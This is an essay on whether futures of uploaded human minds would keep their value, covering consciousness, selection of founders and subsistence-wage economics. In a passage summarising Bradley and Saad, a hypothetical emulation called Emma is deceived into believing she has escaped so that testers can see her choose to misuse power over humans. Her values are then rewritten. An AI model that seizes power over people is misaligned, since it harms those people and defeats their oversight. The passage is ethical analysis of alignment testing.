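# Whether a future of uploaded minds is protected against losing everything of value

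## Uploaded minds and what a safety guarantee would have to promise

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a proposed technology for turning a particular human brain into software. Technicians would scan the brain, build a computer model detailed enough to reproduce that person's thought and behaviour, and run it. The resulting mind is called an emulation. Nobody can yet do this with a human brain, but economists and philosophers have written about the consequences since at least the 1990s, because people could duplicate, speed up and edit a mind that was software.

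Much of that writing concerns how badly such a future could turn out. Some authors think that facts about minds, markets, law or physics would keep a world of emulations from losing everything that makes it worth having. Others, most prominently the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reply that nothing guarantees this and that competition could gradually remove what matters. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because they may mean different things by "losing everything". It might mean the death of the last biological human or a universe without conscious beings, and some authors would apply it to a pleasant future that falls far short of what was possible.

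### From a brain to a running program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a detailed early plan for the technology. Most imaging methods cannot handle a large block of tissue, so technicians would first preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces and scan each piece, matching up the nerve fibres across every cut. The experts who met in Oxford in 2007 to discuss the plan mostly agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Software would then trace the cells in the images, find the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), estimate how each one behaves, and enter the results in a database. Finally, a computer would run the resulting brain model with a simulated body and perhaps simulated surroundings, updating the state of every component from moment to moment.

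Here, a simulation reproduces some properties of a system, typically its outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes. The plan therefore requires a list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they affect one another, but not an understanding of how brains produce intelligence. It also requires that there be a level of detail below which the brain's workings can be ignored, much as a programmer can reproduce an old computer without modelling the currents in its chips. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

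Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success, and the top of the ranking bears directly on value. An emulation that behaves recognisably like a particular person might also fill a social role, for instance by performing every task that a certain job demands. It might have subjective experience of the kind the original had. Or it might be a true continuation of the original, so that someone about to be scanned would have a self-interested reason to care what happens to it. Sandberg and Bostrom leave open how these achievements relate. An emulation economy needs only the job performance, but whether it contains anyone whose life can go well or badly depends on subjective experience, and behaviour would not settle whether emulations have that. As the economist Robin Hanson remarks in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, a good enough model would argue that it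 was conscious as ably as the original person could.

### What software minds could do

Copying has the largest consequences. In Hanson's example, a firm trains one emulation as a lawyer and then makes a billion copies of it. Each copy starts work as an adult, without the decade and a half or so that a human child needs to mature. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, therefore estimates that an emulation population could double in days or less.

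An emulation's speed would depend on its hardware. Hanson told io9 that a mind running twice as fast would cost twice as much to run, and he imagined speeds from a thousandth of human speed to a million times human speed. Operators could also save an emulation, store the file in several places and restart it after an accident. They could run a copy for a single task and then end it. Hanson expects this to be common, because a copy that works an eight-hour shift and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour worked as one that also rests for sixteen hours. Since an emulation is a file, people could also edit it, crudely at first and later perhaps by swapping whole mental functions.

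The abilities that make uploading attractive also make it dangerous. Backups offer something close to immortality, but a thief who steals a backup has a person he can torture for secrets or put to work. Copying spreads rare talent without limit, but it also lets population grow faster than resources, which lowers income per mind. Exact copying would even allow a society to check that its officials still have the goals they started with, by comparing them with stored originals. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises a longer paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes how digital enforcers checked in this way could uphold a constitution over astronomical stretches of time. The same method could preserve a bad constitution. One danger *Against Maxipok* describes is an immortal dictator, possibly an uploaded human, who learns what is morally good and does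 not care.

Most of the debate assumes the society Hanson describes in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation). Copies of very capable humans take over nearly all work. They crowd into a few dense, hot cities of computer hardware, meet in virtual offices, and typically run about a thousand times faster than biological people. Employers can add copies until wages fall to subsistence level, which for an emulation is the cost of its hardware, so emulations work most of the time. Biological humans can no longer earn a living by working, but those who own shares, land or patents live comfortably on the margins of this society. Countries that regulate emulations strictly fall behind those that do not. Hanson assumes light regulation because that case is easier to analyse. He also told io9 that people need to know what is likely "if we do nothing" before they decide what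 to try to change.

### How firm a promise, and against which loss

In this debate, a guarantee is a feature of emulation futures that would preserve value even if nobody acted to protect it. A tax on dangerous kinds of mind might work very well, but it isn't a guarantee, because somebody has to adopt and enforce it. Hanson's do-nothing scenario is therefore the natural test case for a guarantee.

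Guarantees against losing everything of value differ in strength. The strongest claim is that the loss is impossible, which a single coherent account of how it could happen would refute. A weaker claim is that the loss is very unlikely, and anyone defending or disputing it needs an argument about probabilities. The weakest claim is that the loss is not the default, meaning that it might well happen, but only if something went wrong that would not happen in the ordinary course of events.

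Bostrom's paper argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution's record so far gives good grounds to expect further movement in desirable directions. First, the record may owe a good deal to luck, and observers would see a record of success in any case. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, the survivors would still look back on an unbroken ascent. Second, even if the ascent so far was nearly inevitable, there is "no guarantee" that it will continue. Bostrom describes ways it could fail, but he does not predict them and says that agnosticism fits the evidence better. If his scenarios are coherent, they refute the claim that loss is impossible. They also weaken the claim that loss is very unlikely, since a defender must now give a reason for the low probability. On what would happen by default, he says there is no strong reason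 either way, which leaves the modest claim about the default neither proved nor refuted.

A claim of low probability also needs to specify the period it covers. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans become the retirees of the new world, because emulations would share legal and financial systems with them and might hesitate to break those systems. The economist Bryan Caplan answered at Econlib (2016) that emulations live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of emulations has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he calculated, the chance per human year is around 40 per cent. That figure is correct if about a hundred generations pass in the year, since 0.995 multiplied by itself a hundred times is roughly 0.61. It assumes that every generation runs the same risk independently of the last. A defender could argue that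 the risk falls with time because institutions that survive the first dozen generations have proved sturdy, but would need to support that claim. Hanson instead replied that he could offer "few guarantees" and could say little about what happens after the year or two that his scenario lasts.

The losses themselves are of at least four kinds, and they come apart:

- Biological humans die out.
- Value falls to zero. Bostrom's picture of this is a rich and intricate society that contains nobody whose welfare matters, which he calls in a sense uninhabited.
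- The future has some value but misses most of what it could have achieved.
- The total turns negative, because suffering outweighs everything good.

One protection against the first of these would be for courts in the emulation cities to honour every human property title for ever. The retirees would keep their dividends and their descendants would live well, so biological humans would survive, and their good lives would count for something. But the courts could uphold every title whether or not the trillions of emulations are conscious. If they are not, the future consists of a small, happy human settlement and a vast amount of machinery. If they are conscious and wretched, the total value of the future may be far below zero.

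A measure that protects against one loss can cause another. *Against Maxipok* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of human extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but whose authoritarian rule would lower the value of all future civilisation by 5 per cent. If a surviving free civilisation is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it, so the government would make the future worse in expectation despite removing the risk of extinction. These figures are stipulated, and an initial extinction risk above 5 per cent would reverse the result.

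### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom fears that what he calls eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. These are conscious beings who keep up activities they value for their own sake, such as love, art, friendship and play. Their rivals in his paper have either outsourced so much of their thinking that they are no longer conscious, or remained conscious but spend their lives on endless drudgery. If the rivals are more productive, selection favours them, because they copy themselves or gain resources faster and grow at the eudaemonic agents' expense. Bostrom notes, however, that "outcompeted" can mean two different outcomes.

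Eudaemonic agents can be outcompeted in two senses. In the familiar ecological sense, their rivals gradually gain the resources they used to hold, until the eudaemonic agents become extinct. In the other sense, they may survive indefinitely in undiminished numbers, but they form an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of its wealth. This can happen without any theft. If the eudaemonic agents begin with half of all wealth and keep exactly what they have while everyone else's wealth doubles ten times, their share drops to just under a tenth of one per cent. At the monthly doubling that Hanson thinks possible for an emulation economy, this would take ten months.

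Bostrom regards the shrinking share as a disaster too. He compares the rivals to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. He concedes that strict property rights might confine the rivals to resources the eudaemonic agents did not already own, but most of the universe belongs to nobody yet.

Bostrom qualifies this argument later in the paper. A falling share of wealth is harmful only if the rivals take something that the eudaemonic agents could have had. If unconscious machines create wealth that would not otherwise exist, and some of it reaches the eudaemonic agents, those agents can end up with more resources in total even as their share falls. He gives non-sentient robots that own property as a theoretical example. So a steady fall in the eudaemonic share towards zero would not by itself prove a loss. One would also have to know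 whether the growing sector was using up a fixed stock, such as the reachable stars, or creating new wealth.

### A floor is not a share

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a secure and pleasant future might still be a great loss. It sets the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future worth more than 0.9 is a eutopia, and one worth more than 0.5 is "mostly-great". These values are defined by gambles, so a future is worth less than half as much as eutopia if an even chance of eutopia or near-term extinction would be better than having that future for sure. Extinction means that the human population goes to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, so a world of flourishing emulations with no biological humans would not count as extinct.

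Moorhouse and MacAskill's central example is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. It would be hard to ask for a higher floor on value (a level below which the future would not fall). Yet they argue that this world could still have a low share of value, meaning that it realises only a small fraction of the best achievable value.

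One reason is scale, since human civilisation could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, and common-sense utopia, which does not reach beyond the solar system, would achieve even less. On this view, size alone would not be enough, because the best uses of matter and energy may produce far more value than merely good ones.

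Another reason is that a single flaw can remove much of a future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill model that value as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, only about 7 per cent of the roughly 0.48 scored by one at the 99.9th percentile. These results depend heavily on the factors being independent. If a society wise enough to get one thing right tends to get the others right, good futures are more common than in the model.

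One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's candidate factors is the treatment of digital beings, which applies directly to emulations. Humans might own such beings as they own other software, and the beings might then live far worse lives than they could have had. But giving digital beings full voting rights is also risky, because if they multiply faster than humans, they will soon hold most of the votes. On a moral view that gives special importance to human values, almost everything worthwhile could then disappear. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

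The natural reply is that value has a ceiling and common-sense utopia is already close to it. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is such a tiny part of the total that value behaves locally as though it had no ceiling, and scale matters again. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and good and bad things count separately, then one star system's worth of bad things in a universe-wide civilisation can outweigh half of the achievable good. A version that first nets good against bad does make great futures easy to reach, but it has an odd consequence. A million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad would together be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make the whole mostly great.

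This survey shows that most tidy theories of value are demanding, but it gives less reason to think that common-sense utopia is a poor outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it seems bizarre to prefer a slim chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, to an extraordinarily good future for certain. A reader who is surer of that reaction than of any formula for adding up value across galaxies may reject the formula. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one also sounds barren, but the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* calls that impression a mistake. Today's world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than that fraction, and few people would call such a world empty.

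People can reach a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay, observes that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. After working through the arguments, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it might be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1 per cent. He raised it mainly because some people may aim at the good and strike bargains with the rest, but a guarantee would have to hold without that deliberate effort.

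On most of the theories that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider, then, no feature of an emulation future could guarantee a high share of value. The same is true of futures without emulations, so this is not an objection to uploading in particular. The fair comparison is between an emulation future and its alternatives, and Hanson once quantified that comparison.

### Two economists score the same future

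In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three scenarios on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is now, the emulation age as Hanson's book describes it, and that same age if it ends in human extinction within one objective year.

Hanson protested that he had written as an expert on facts and that his values should not affect anyone's opinion of the book. He then took the questions to be about the value of the entire future, so he read "Earth as it currently exists" as a history in which neither emulations nor any other form of AI ever appear. He gave a score of 2 to humans continuing that way until they naturally go extinct, and 5 to reaching the emulation stage with a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans go extinct a year later, the score falls to 4.9. Never developing emulations or AI therefore lowers the score thirty times as much as the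 extinction of biological humans does.

In his reply at Econlib (2016), Caplan accused Hanson of "treating imminent human extinction as a minor cost of progress". Caplan said he was not at all worried that machines would wipe out mankind, but that if they did, it would be the worst thing that ever happened, and even an infinite population of emulations would not mitigate it. Hanson answered in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" when the total value of the future is huge.

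That arithmetic is right, since a small share of an enormous total can exceed everything that has gone wrong in history so far. But it does not answer Caplan, who objects to the exchange rate under which a thriving emulation civilisation can make up for the death of everyone now alive. Their dispute over the exchange rate rests on a disagreement about who counts. Caplan had already written at Econlib that Hanson's lack of interest in biological people makes sense if emulations are literally conscious, but not otherwise. Hanson replied that Caplan's horror makes sense only to those who think moral value requires a body with plenty of oxygen atoms in it. Each assumed an answer to whether emulations have subjective experience, which the 2008 roadmap had left open. Settling that question might not reconcile them, because a person can grant that emulations are conscious and still hold that new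 happy lives do not cancel the killing of existing people.

The scores do not convert into shares of value on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, because Caplan's zero was hell and theirs is extinction. Hanson complained that he could not interpret "hell" without knowing how many people suffer it and for how long. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked critics to judge the book on the scope and accuracy of its forecasts and to set aside the value they place on the scenario. That is reasonable for a book of forecasts, but it leaves the question of protection open, since two people can accept every forecast and disagree about whether the result is a triumph or a catastrophe. A protection that failed to save biological humans would have failed at what matters most to Caplan, but by Hanson's scoring it would have saved 4.9 points out of 5, provided that the remaining emulations still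 had the minds and motives that make human lives worth counting.

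## Whether starting from human minds secures human values

An emulation has the goals of the person it copies, which is the simplest reason to expect an emulation future to be worth having. Engineers who write a mind from scratch have to give it goals and may give it bad ones. In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for Scientific American, Hanson said that emulations "inherit their desires from the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". They would therefore want mostly what humans want, even where those desires no longer serve a purpose.

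The argument from inheritance turns this observation into a protection:

1. Emulations copy particular people.
2. Those people have values worth keeping.
3. The copy preserves those values, along with the conscious experience that gives them their worth.
4. So the future begins with valuable minds in charge.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether an uploaded mind would have experiences. A program might hold every opinion of the person it copies, and defend them in the same words, without feeling anything.

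### Whether a faithful copy would be conscious

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, so silicon can support it as well as neurons can if the organisation is right. Biological theorists hold that it depends on the biology itself. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) defends functionalism with a thought experiment about replacing a brain piece by piece.

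Suppose that tiny devices enter a brain, and each learns to imitate one neuron and then replaces it. Each device responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves as before, even once the whole brain is artificial. Consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay throughout. If it vanished at one replacement, that replacement could be split into smaller and smaller steps, until a whole inner life had to depend on one minute component, which is very hard to believe. If it faded, people halfway through might see in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that colours look as they always did. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so badly wrong about its own experience. That leaves the possibility that consciousness stays throughout.

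Chalmers concludes that any two systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states. This also answers the objection that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. A simulated computer is a real computer because being a computer, unlike being wet, consists in a pattern of organisation. The argument assumes that a program can compute what neurons do. He grants that otherwise no program could be a perfect functional copy.

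Mogensen (2024), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness does not require any particular material, and then tries to block it. His reply assumes that the boundary between conscious and unconscious is vague, and that conscious brain activity is holistic in a certain way, so that it does not divide neatly into parts. Someone who accepts both assumptions could say that there is no definite answer about whether the half-replaced person is conscious. This is less absurd than saying that he is clear-headed but wrong about every colour he sees.

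Artificial neurons in a skull also differ from a program on an ordinary computer. As *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) explains, integrated information theory ties consciousness to a physical causal structure that standard computers lack. On such a theory, chips wired together like neurons might be conscious while a perfect software model of the same brain was not. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) leaves more room for conscious emulations, since it does not require biological material. But it does require the machine's own physical dynamics to realise the brain's organisation, and it isn't enough that the machine can be described as running the right computation. If either view is correct, the choice of hardware could determine whether an emulation has experiences, and firms would normally make that choice on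 price.

Some scientists rule out conscious software. The neuroscientist Anil Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay which argues, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, that consciousness is a property of living systems rather than of computation. Chalmers replies to such views that nobody understands how neurons could produce experience either, and that nobody has found a difference in principle between neurons and silicon. That is a fair reason to treat the two alike until someone finds one, but a weaker reason to be confident that software could be conscious, because no one knows which features of a brain matter.

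Experts tend to think that brain emulations could be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters how likely it was that various kinds of computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The median answer was 88 per cent for brain simulations (mean 81.3 per cent) and 70 per cent for machine learning systems. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already take digital minds seriously. They also cite a 2020 survey of philosophers of mind in which functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, though only about 36 per cent accepted or leaned towards it.

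### Mandelbaum on what a wiring diagram leaves out

Chalmers assumes a perfect copy. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) asks what a realistic copy would contain. He examines the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, because much of the optimism about emulation rests on the idea that copying this map would copy the mind.

The map omits much of what affects how people think and feel. Neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, change how neurons respond to one another and can switch a whole circuit on or off. Even in a roundworm with about 300 neurons, every neuron and connection is subject to them. The map also omits hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs. A drug can make someone sleepy, tranquil, excited or delusional, probably without altering any connections, so two brains with identical wiring can be in very different psychological states.

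Mandelbaum argues that functionalists must choose between two positions. They can accept the biological theory, in which case the emulation is not conscious. Or they can become what he calls subneural functionalists and say that the organisation that matters lies below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. Emulation would then still be possible in principle, but engineers could no longer copy a brain without understanding or recording most of its detail, which was the main attraction. He thinks the project would be unfeasible even in the medium to far term if they had to copy the brain molecule by molecule.

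He claims only that the biological theory is one of very few serious theories available, not that it is true. Part of the case for it comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who cites an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then picks out one row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can still name only three or four of the twelve letters. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but could report only a few, which counts against theories that equate being conscious of something with being able to report it. Other researchers dispute that reading. Even if Block is right, the result does not show that biological tissue is essential, since a detailed emulation would copy early visual processing as well as the processes used for reporting.

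Mandelbaum's point about chemistry is sound, and emulation researchers have largely accepted it. Hanson told Horgan that emulation needs scans with enough "spatial and chemical resolution". An MIT neuroscientist told the university's McGovern Institute for Brain Research that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to simulate a brain, and he proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. There is less agreement about how much of the body an emulation would need. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), some researchers think a faithful emulation would need a fairly accurate reconstruction of the original body, because hormones and metabolism constantly shape experience. Others expect an adaptable brain model to work with any body that gives it adequate feedback. The missing chemistry therefore mainly affects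 how soon anyone could build an emulation and how good the early ones would be, and does not show that a sufficiently detailed one would lack experience.

Mandelbaum also argues that a copy without feelings might have no desires, because desiring something seems to involve feeling a certain way. On many theories, a being without desires cannot have beliefs either, because a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. The copy would then be a giant calculator that its owners could neither understand nor motivate. If Mandelbaum is right, a copy that lacked experience would also lack the original person's values.

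A lack of motivation would also limit the damage, because a copy that did nothing would earn no money and nobody would make a billion of it. A copy that reproduced every cause of action in the original brain and lacked only the experience would be dangerous. It would still work and seek higher pay, whether or not philosophers called what moved it a desire.

### An error that nobody would notice

A good emulation would act as if it had feelings, and Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expects many people to conclude that it does. Chalmers likewise expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious, and calling them zombies will seem bigoted. Both forecasts are plausible, but they would be just as plausible if the emulations felt nothing. No instrument detects consciousness, and emulations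 that lacked it could still sell well.

So a society could make this mistake at the very beginning and never correct it. Suppose emulations take over nearly all work and, eventually, nearly all resources. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that if biological humans die out and emulations are not conscious, the experiences that make life worth living could be gone for good. This could happen without war, malice, or the slow competitive pressure that worries Bostrom. If some human property owners survive, as Hanson expects, some value remains, but only as much as one small settlement can provide.

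A large population of emulations gives no protection, because if ordinary computers cannot support experience, every emulation running on one lacks it. The respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey were judging whether *some* brain simulation could in principle be conscious, so their doubts about any particular commercial product should be at least as large. The median figure therefore implies at least a 12 per cent chance that emulations on the market would lack experience, and the sample probably leans towards believers in digital consciousness. These numbers support the claim that an unconscious future is not the default, but they don't show that it is very unlikely.

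On a few philosophers' views, a city of emulations without experience would still contain somebody who matters morally. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can go well or badly for it. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen argues that if getting what it wants is good for a being, then things can go well or badly for some beings with no capacity for consciousness. These arguments leave open how much the city's achievements would be worth. Chalmers says that an unconscious copy's life would have "greatly diminished meaning and value", and a society of such copies would be a poor substitute for what most people hope to preserve.

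Emulations might also be conscious but have different emotions from ours because their mental hardware is different, and Scientific American points out that these emotions need not be as positive. Chalmers thinks an extension of the replacement argument makes such differences unlikely in a perfect copy, but the argument is less reassuring about an imperfect copy that is just good enough to sell.

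### A few hundred founders

Even if emulations are fully conscious, the argument needs the people who are copied to have values worth keeping. Those people would not be a random sample of humanity. Hanson told Horgan that most emulations will descend from "a few hundred humans", those most productive in that economy.

His 1994 article explains how copies of a few people could fill so many jobs. An emulated contract lawyer with no strong feelings about whether there should be more of her would agree to be copied if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. She might agree even if the copy started out in debt for its own hardware. Even if most lawyers refused such terms, one who accepted could keep making copies until wages in the profession fell to the lowest level she would tolerate. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of her. The typical lawyer's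 attitudes would therefore have almost no influence on the outcome.

That weakens any appeal to ordinary human decency. If one person in 100,000 combined extraordinary talent with indifference to everybody else, a world of eight billion would have about 80,000 such people, more than enough to supply a few hundred founders. Selection need not favour them, however. Hanson notes that a large family of identical workers might have an advantage in building a reputation, and a family that depends on its reputation has good reason to choose an honest original. But whether the founders turn out kind or callous depends on what employers reward, which the inheritance argument does not cover.

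The scanning process would also affect who volunteers. Chalmers reports that many people expect the first workable method to destroy the brain, and he sets out an argument that this kills the patient. If a scan left Dave's brain intact, the man on the table would surely still be Dave, and the program would be a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the man should turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking people survive uploading, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before a destructive scan. The first emulations would therefore come disproportionately from people who do not hesitate, because they reject the argument, enjoy risk or have little to lose.

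Later success would depend on similar attitudes. In Hanson's economy, many copies are made for one task and then deleted. A person who regards each deletion as a death will either refuse this work or suffer from it, and either way will lose ground to someone who regards it as no worse than forgetting an afternoon. The relaxed view may be correct, in which case selection for it does no harm. Selection would be more worrying if people who care little about the deletion of their own copies also tended to care little about what happens to others. Psychologists could start investigating that now with questionnaires.

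### Great age, speed and power

Even a well-chosen founder would soon be living in conditions that no human has experienced. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through three centuries in about four months. In his 1994 article, Hanson suggests that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, emulations might "go crazy in some now unknown way" or gradually lose the ability to learn. He proposes keeping backups from before the age when this happens and training new workers from those.

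This remedy might preserve character fairly well, since society would keep returning to minds that had not yet gone wrong. But someone must recognise the decline and order the restart. An employer would do this promptly for a worker. An emulation running a government or a large firm would have to accept other people's judgment over its own, perhaps that of subordinates who think a thousand times more slowly.

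Hanson expects steep hierarchies among emulations, with some like "gods" in comparison to others. He also notes that someone could torture an emulation without leaving physical evidence. Humans are already capable of torture, and a faithful copy would preserve that capacity along with everything admirable. Hanson thinks familiar human values suited our ancestors' environments. Those ancestors lived among people of roughly their own speed and strength, who could resist or leave. An emulation would inherit their dispositions without those checks. Some people stay decent when nobody can stop them, so powerful emulations would not necessarily behave badly. But the original person's conduct in an ordinary human life would be weak evidence of how the copy would behave with such power.

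### Emulations that copy nobody in particular

Early emulations might not be faithful copies of anyone. Hanson expects most "proto-uploads", models that miss some important detail such as the hormonal regulation of emotion, to go mad or attempt suicide. Developers would discard these. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation research, considers discarding imperfect emulations an ethical problem, and adds that tests for a successful emulation depend on what the testers assume about the mind. A commercial tester would mainly check whether an emulation can do the job, and so might keep one that works hard but cannot love anyone.

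*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes the development of an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company called OpenMind scans thousands of volunteers and sets many of Emma's parameters to averages across their brains, so she begins as an incoherent composite who hardly has beliefs. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she resembles a person in a dream or a psychosis, and after another million or so she becomes coherent. The company then tests what she would do with power over humans. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and when she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. Engineers induce fear and anxiety until she stops having unwelcome thoughts, and they give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. After further testing on interacting copies, for about ten billion subjective years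 in all, the company puts her on general sale.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and the destruction of many earlier Emmas. They argue that doubt about whether Emma is conscious does not excuse this treatment. They regard biological theories of consciousness as poorly supported, and say it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. But they argue that even a 1 per cent chance that her interests are comparable to a human's would mean her treatment needs a justification, because there are so many copies and they endure it for so long. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds and aligning them in this way.

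The same probability supports very different conclusions in the two debates. A 50 per cent chance that someone is suffering is ample reason for caution. The same odds are very weak protection for the whole value of the future, because they leave an even chance that nobody is conscious.

Emma's story also shows how the inheritance argument can fail at its first claim, that emulations copy particular people. She is not a copy of any one person, and by the time she is released, OpenMind has largely shaped her values. She is also not in charge of anything, since she cannot vote, own property or refuse a task. Bradley and Saad do not present this as a forecast, but the company's motive is realistic. OpenMind reshapes Emma because it does not trust a human-like mind with that much power, and a developer who shares this distrust has a reason to change the human values that the argument expects emulations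 to inherit.

Suppose all the premises hold, so that technicians make faithful, conscious copies of good people, who stay sane and decent and hold real power. The first generation of emulations is then as valuable as a human society of the same people, and probably much larger. This is a good start, and a better one than a world run by software that never had human concerns, but it implies nothing about later generations. Owners might edit the copies' goals, or competition might favour minds with less and less inner life. Hanson's 1994 article makes it seem natural that emulations would inherit human values, but he also predicts in it that fast and cheap copying may once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on those values.

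A society could keep the original scans so that later generations could consult them and measure how far their own values had changed. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* mentions that emulations might provide a "ground-truth" for human values, but does not develop the idea. Somebody would still have to maintain the archive, compare it with the living population and act on any differences.

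## Whether lives at subsistence wages would be worth living

Faithful copies of decent people would still have to pay for the computers they ran on. Hanson has argued since 1994 that nearly all of them would earn a subsistence wage, just enough to cover that cost. He also thinks there would be an enormous number of these lives and that most would be worth living. Together these claims make an economic case that such a future would retain at least some value.

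### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

Wages in rich countries are high partly because employers cannot manufacture workers, and for the last few centuries wealth has grown faster than population. Emulation would end that shortage of workers, because copying a trained emulation requires only another computer to run it on. In his 1994 article, Hanson argues that anyone who can borrow the price of the computer gains by making a copy, as long as the copy will earn more than it costs, and that each new copy lowers pay a little by competing for work. Pay would keep falling until it reached the cost of the hardware, or until no capable emulation would agree to be copied on those terms.

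An example with invented figures illustrates the mechanism. Output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, and capital is fixed at 100. Each worker earns what one extra worker would add to output, which under this formula is half of output per worker. A single worker produces 10 and earns 5, and the owners of the capital receive the other 5. If a copy costs 0.05 to run, copying stays profitable until there are 10,000 workers.

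| Workers | Output | Wage per worker | All wages | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.10 | 250 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 |

Output has risen a hundredfold, while the wage has fallen to a hundredth of its starting level. The owners of capital now receive 500 instead of 5, if they can keep their property. Further growth would not restore the old wage. If capital quadrupled to 400, copying would resume until there were 40,000 workers, each again earning 0.05. Hanson's forecast that total wealth would rise while pay collapsed is therefore consistent. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what all these emulations would produce, Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what emulations need to run, such as computers, energy and cooling.

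Caplan thinks growth would be much slower than in Hanson's scenario. He argues that zoning rules, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent an economy from doubling every month, and he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. Hardware bottlenecks would also make wages fall less. In the example, copying would stop at 100 workers if a copy cost 0.50 to run. But as long as anyone was free to make copies, the wage would still equal the cost of running one, however fast the economy grew.

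Hanson concedes that few people today who would make productive emulations would accept subsistence wages. He expects those few to multiply, helped by lenders who seek them out because they are the most likely to repay, so that before long most workers would descend from people who "value life even when life is hard". Hanson doesn't expect these workers to become as poor as possible, since a family of copies that multiplied recklessly would run out of money. The families that last would spend on training or leisure when it paid for itself and would give up other comforts.

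### From cheap workers to a floor on value

The economic argument for a floor can be put like this:

1. An emulation economy needs the work of capable, motivated, human-like minds.
2. Such minds mostly have lives worth living, even when they are poor.
3. There would be very many of them.
4. So the total value of the future would be well above zero.

Hanson does not set the argument out in this form, but he has defended its central moral claim. The bioethicist James Hughes called the scenario in the 1994 article a "dismal, elitist utopia", and he and Hanson debated the article by email in 2006. Hanson said that creating creatures with lives worth living should count as a moral good, just as he thinks others did a good thing in creating him.

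The claim that the economy needs human-like minds holds only while nobody can do the same work more cheaply with parts of minds. Even while it holds, the argument depends mostly on whether poor emulations would have good lives.

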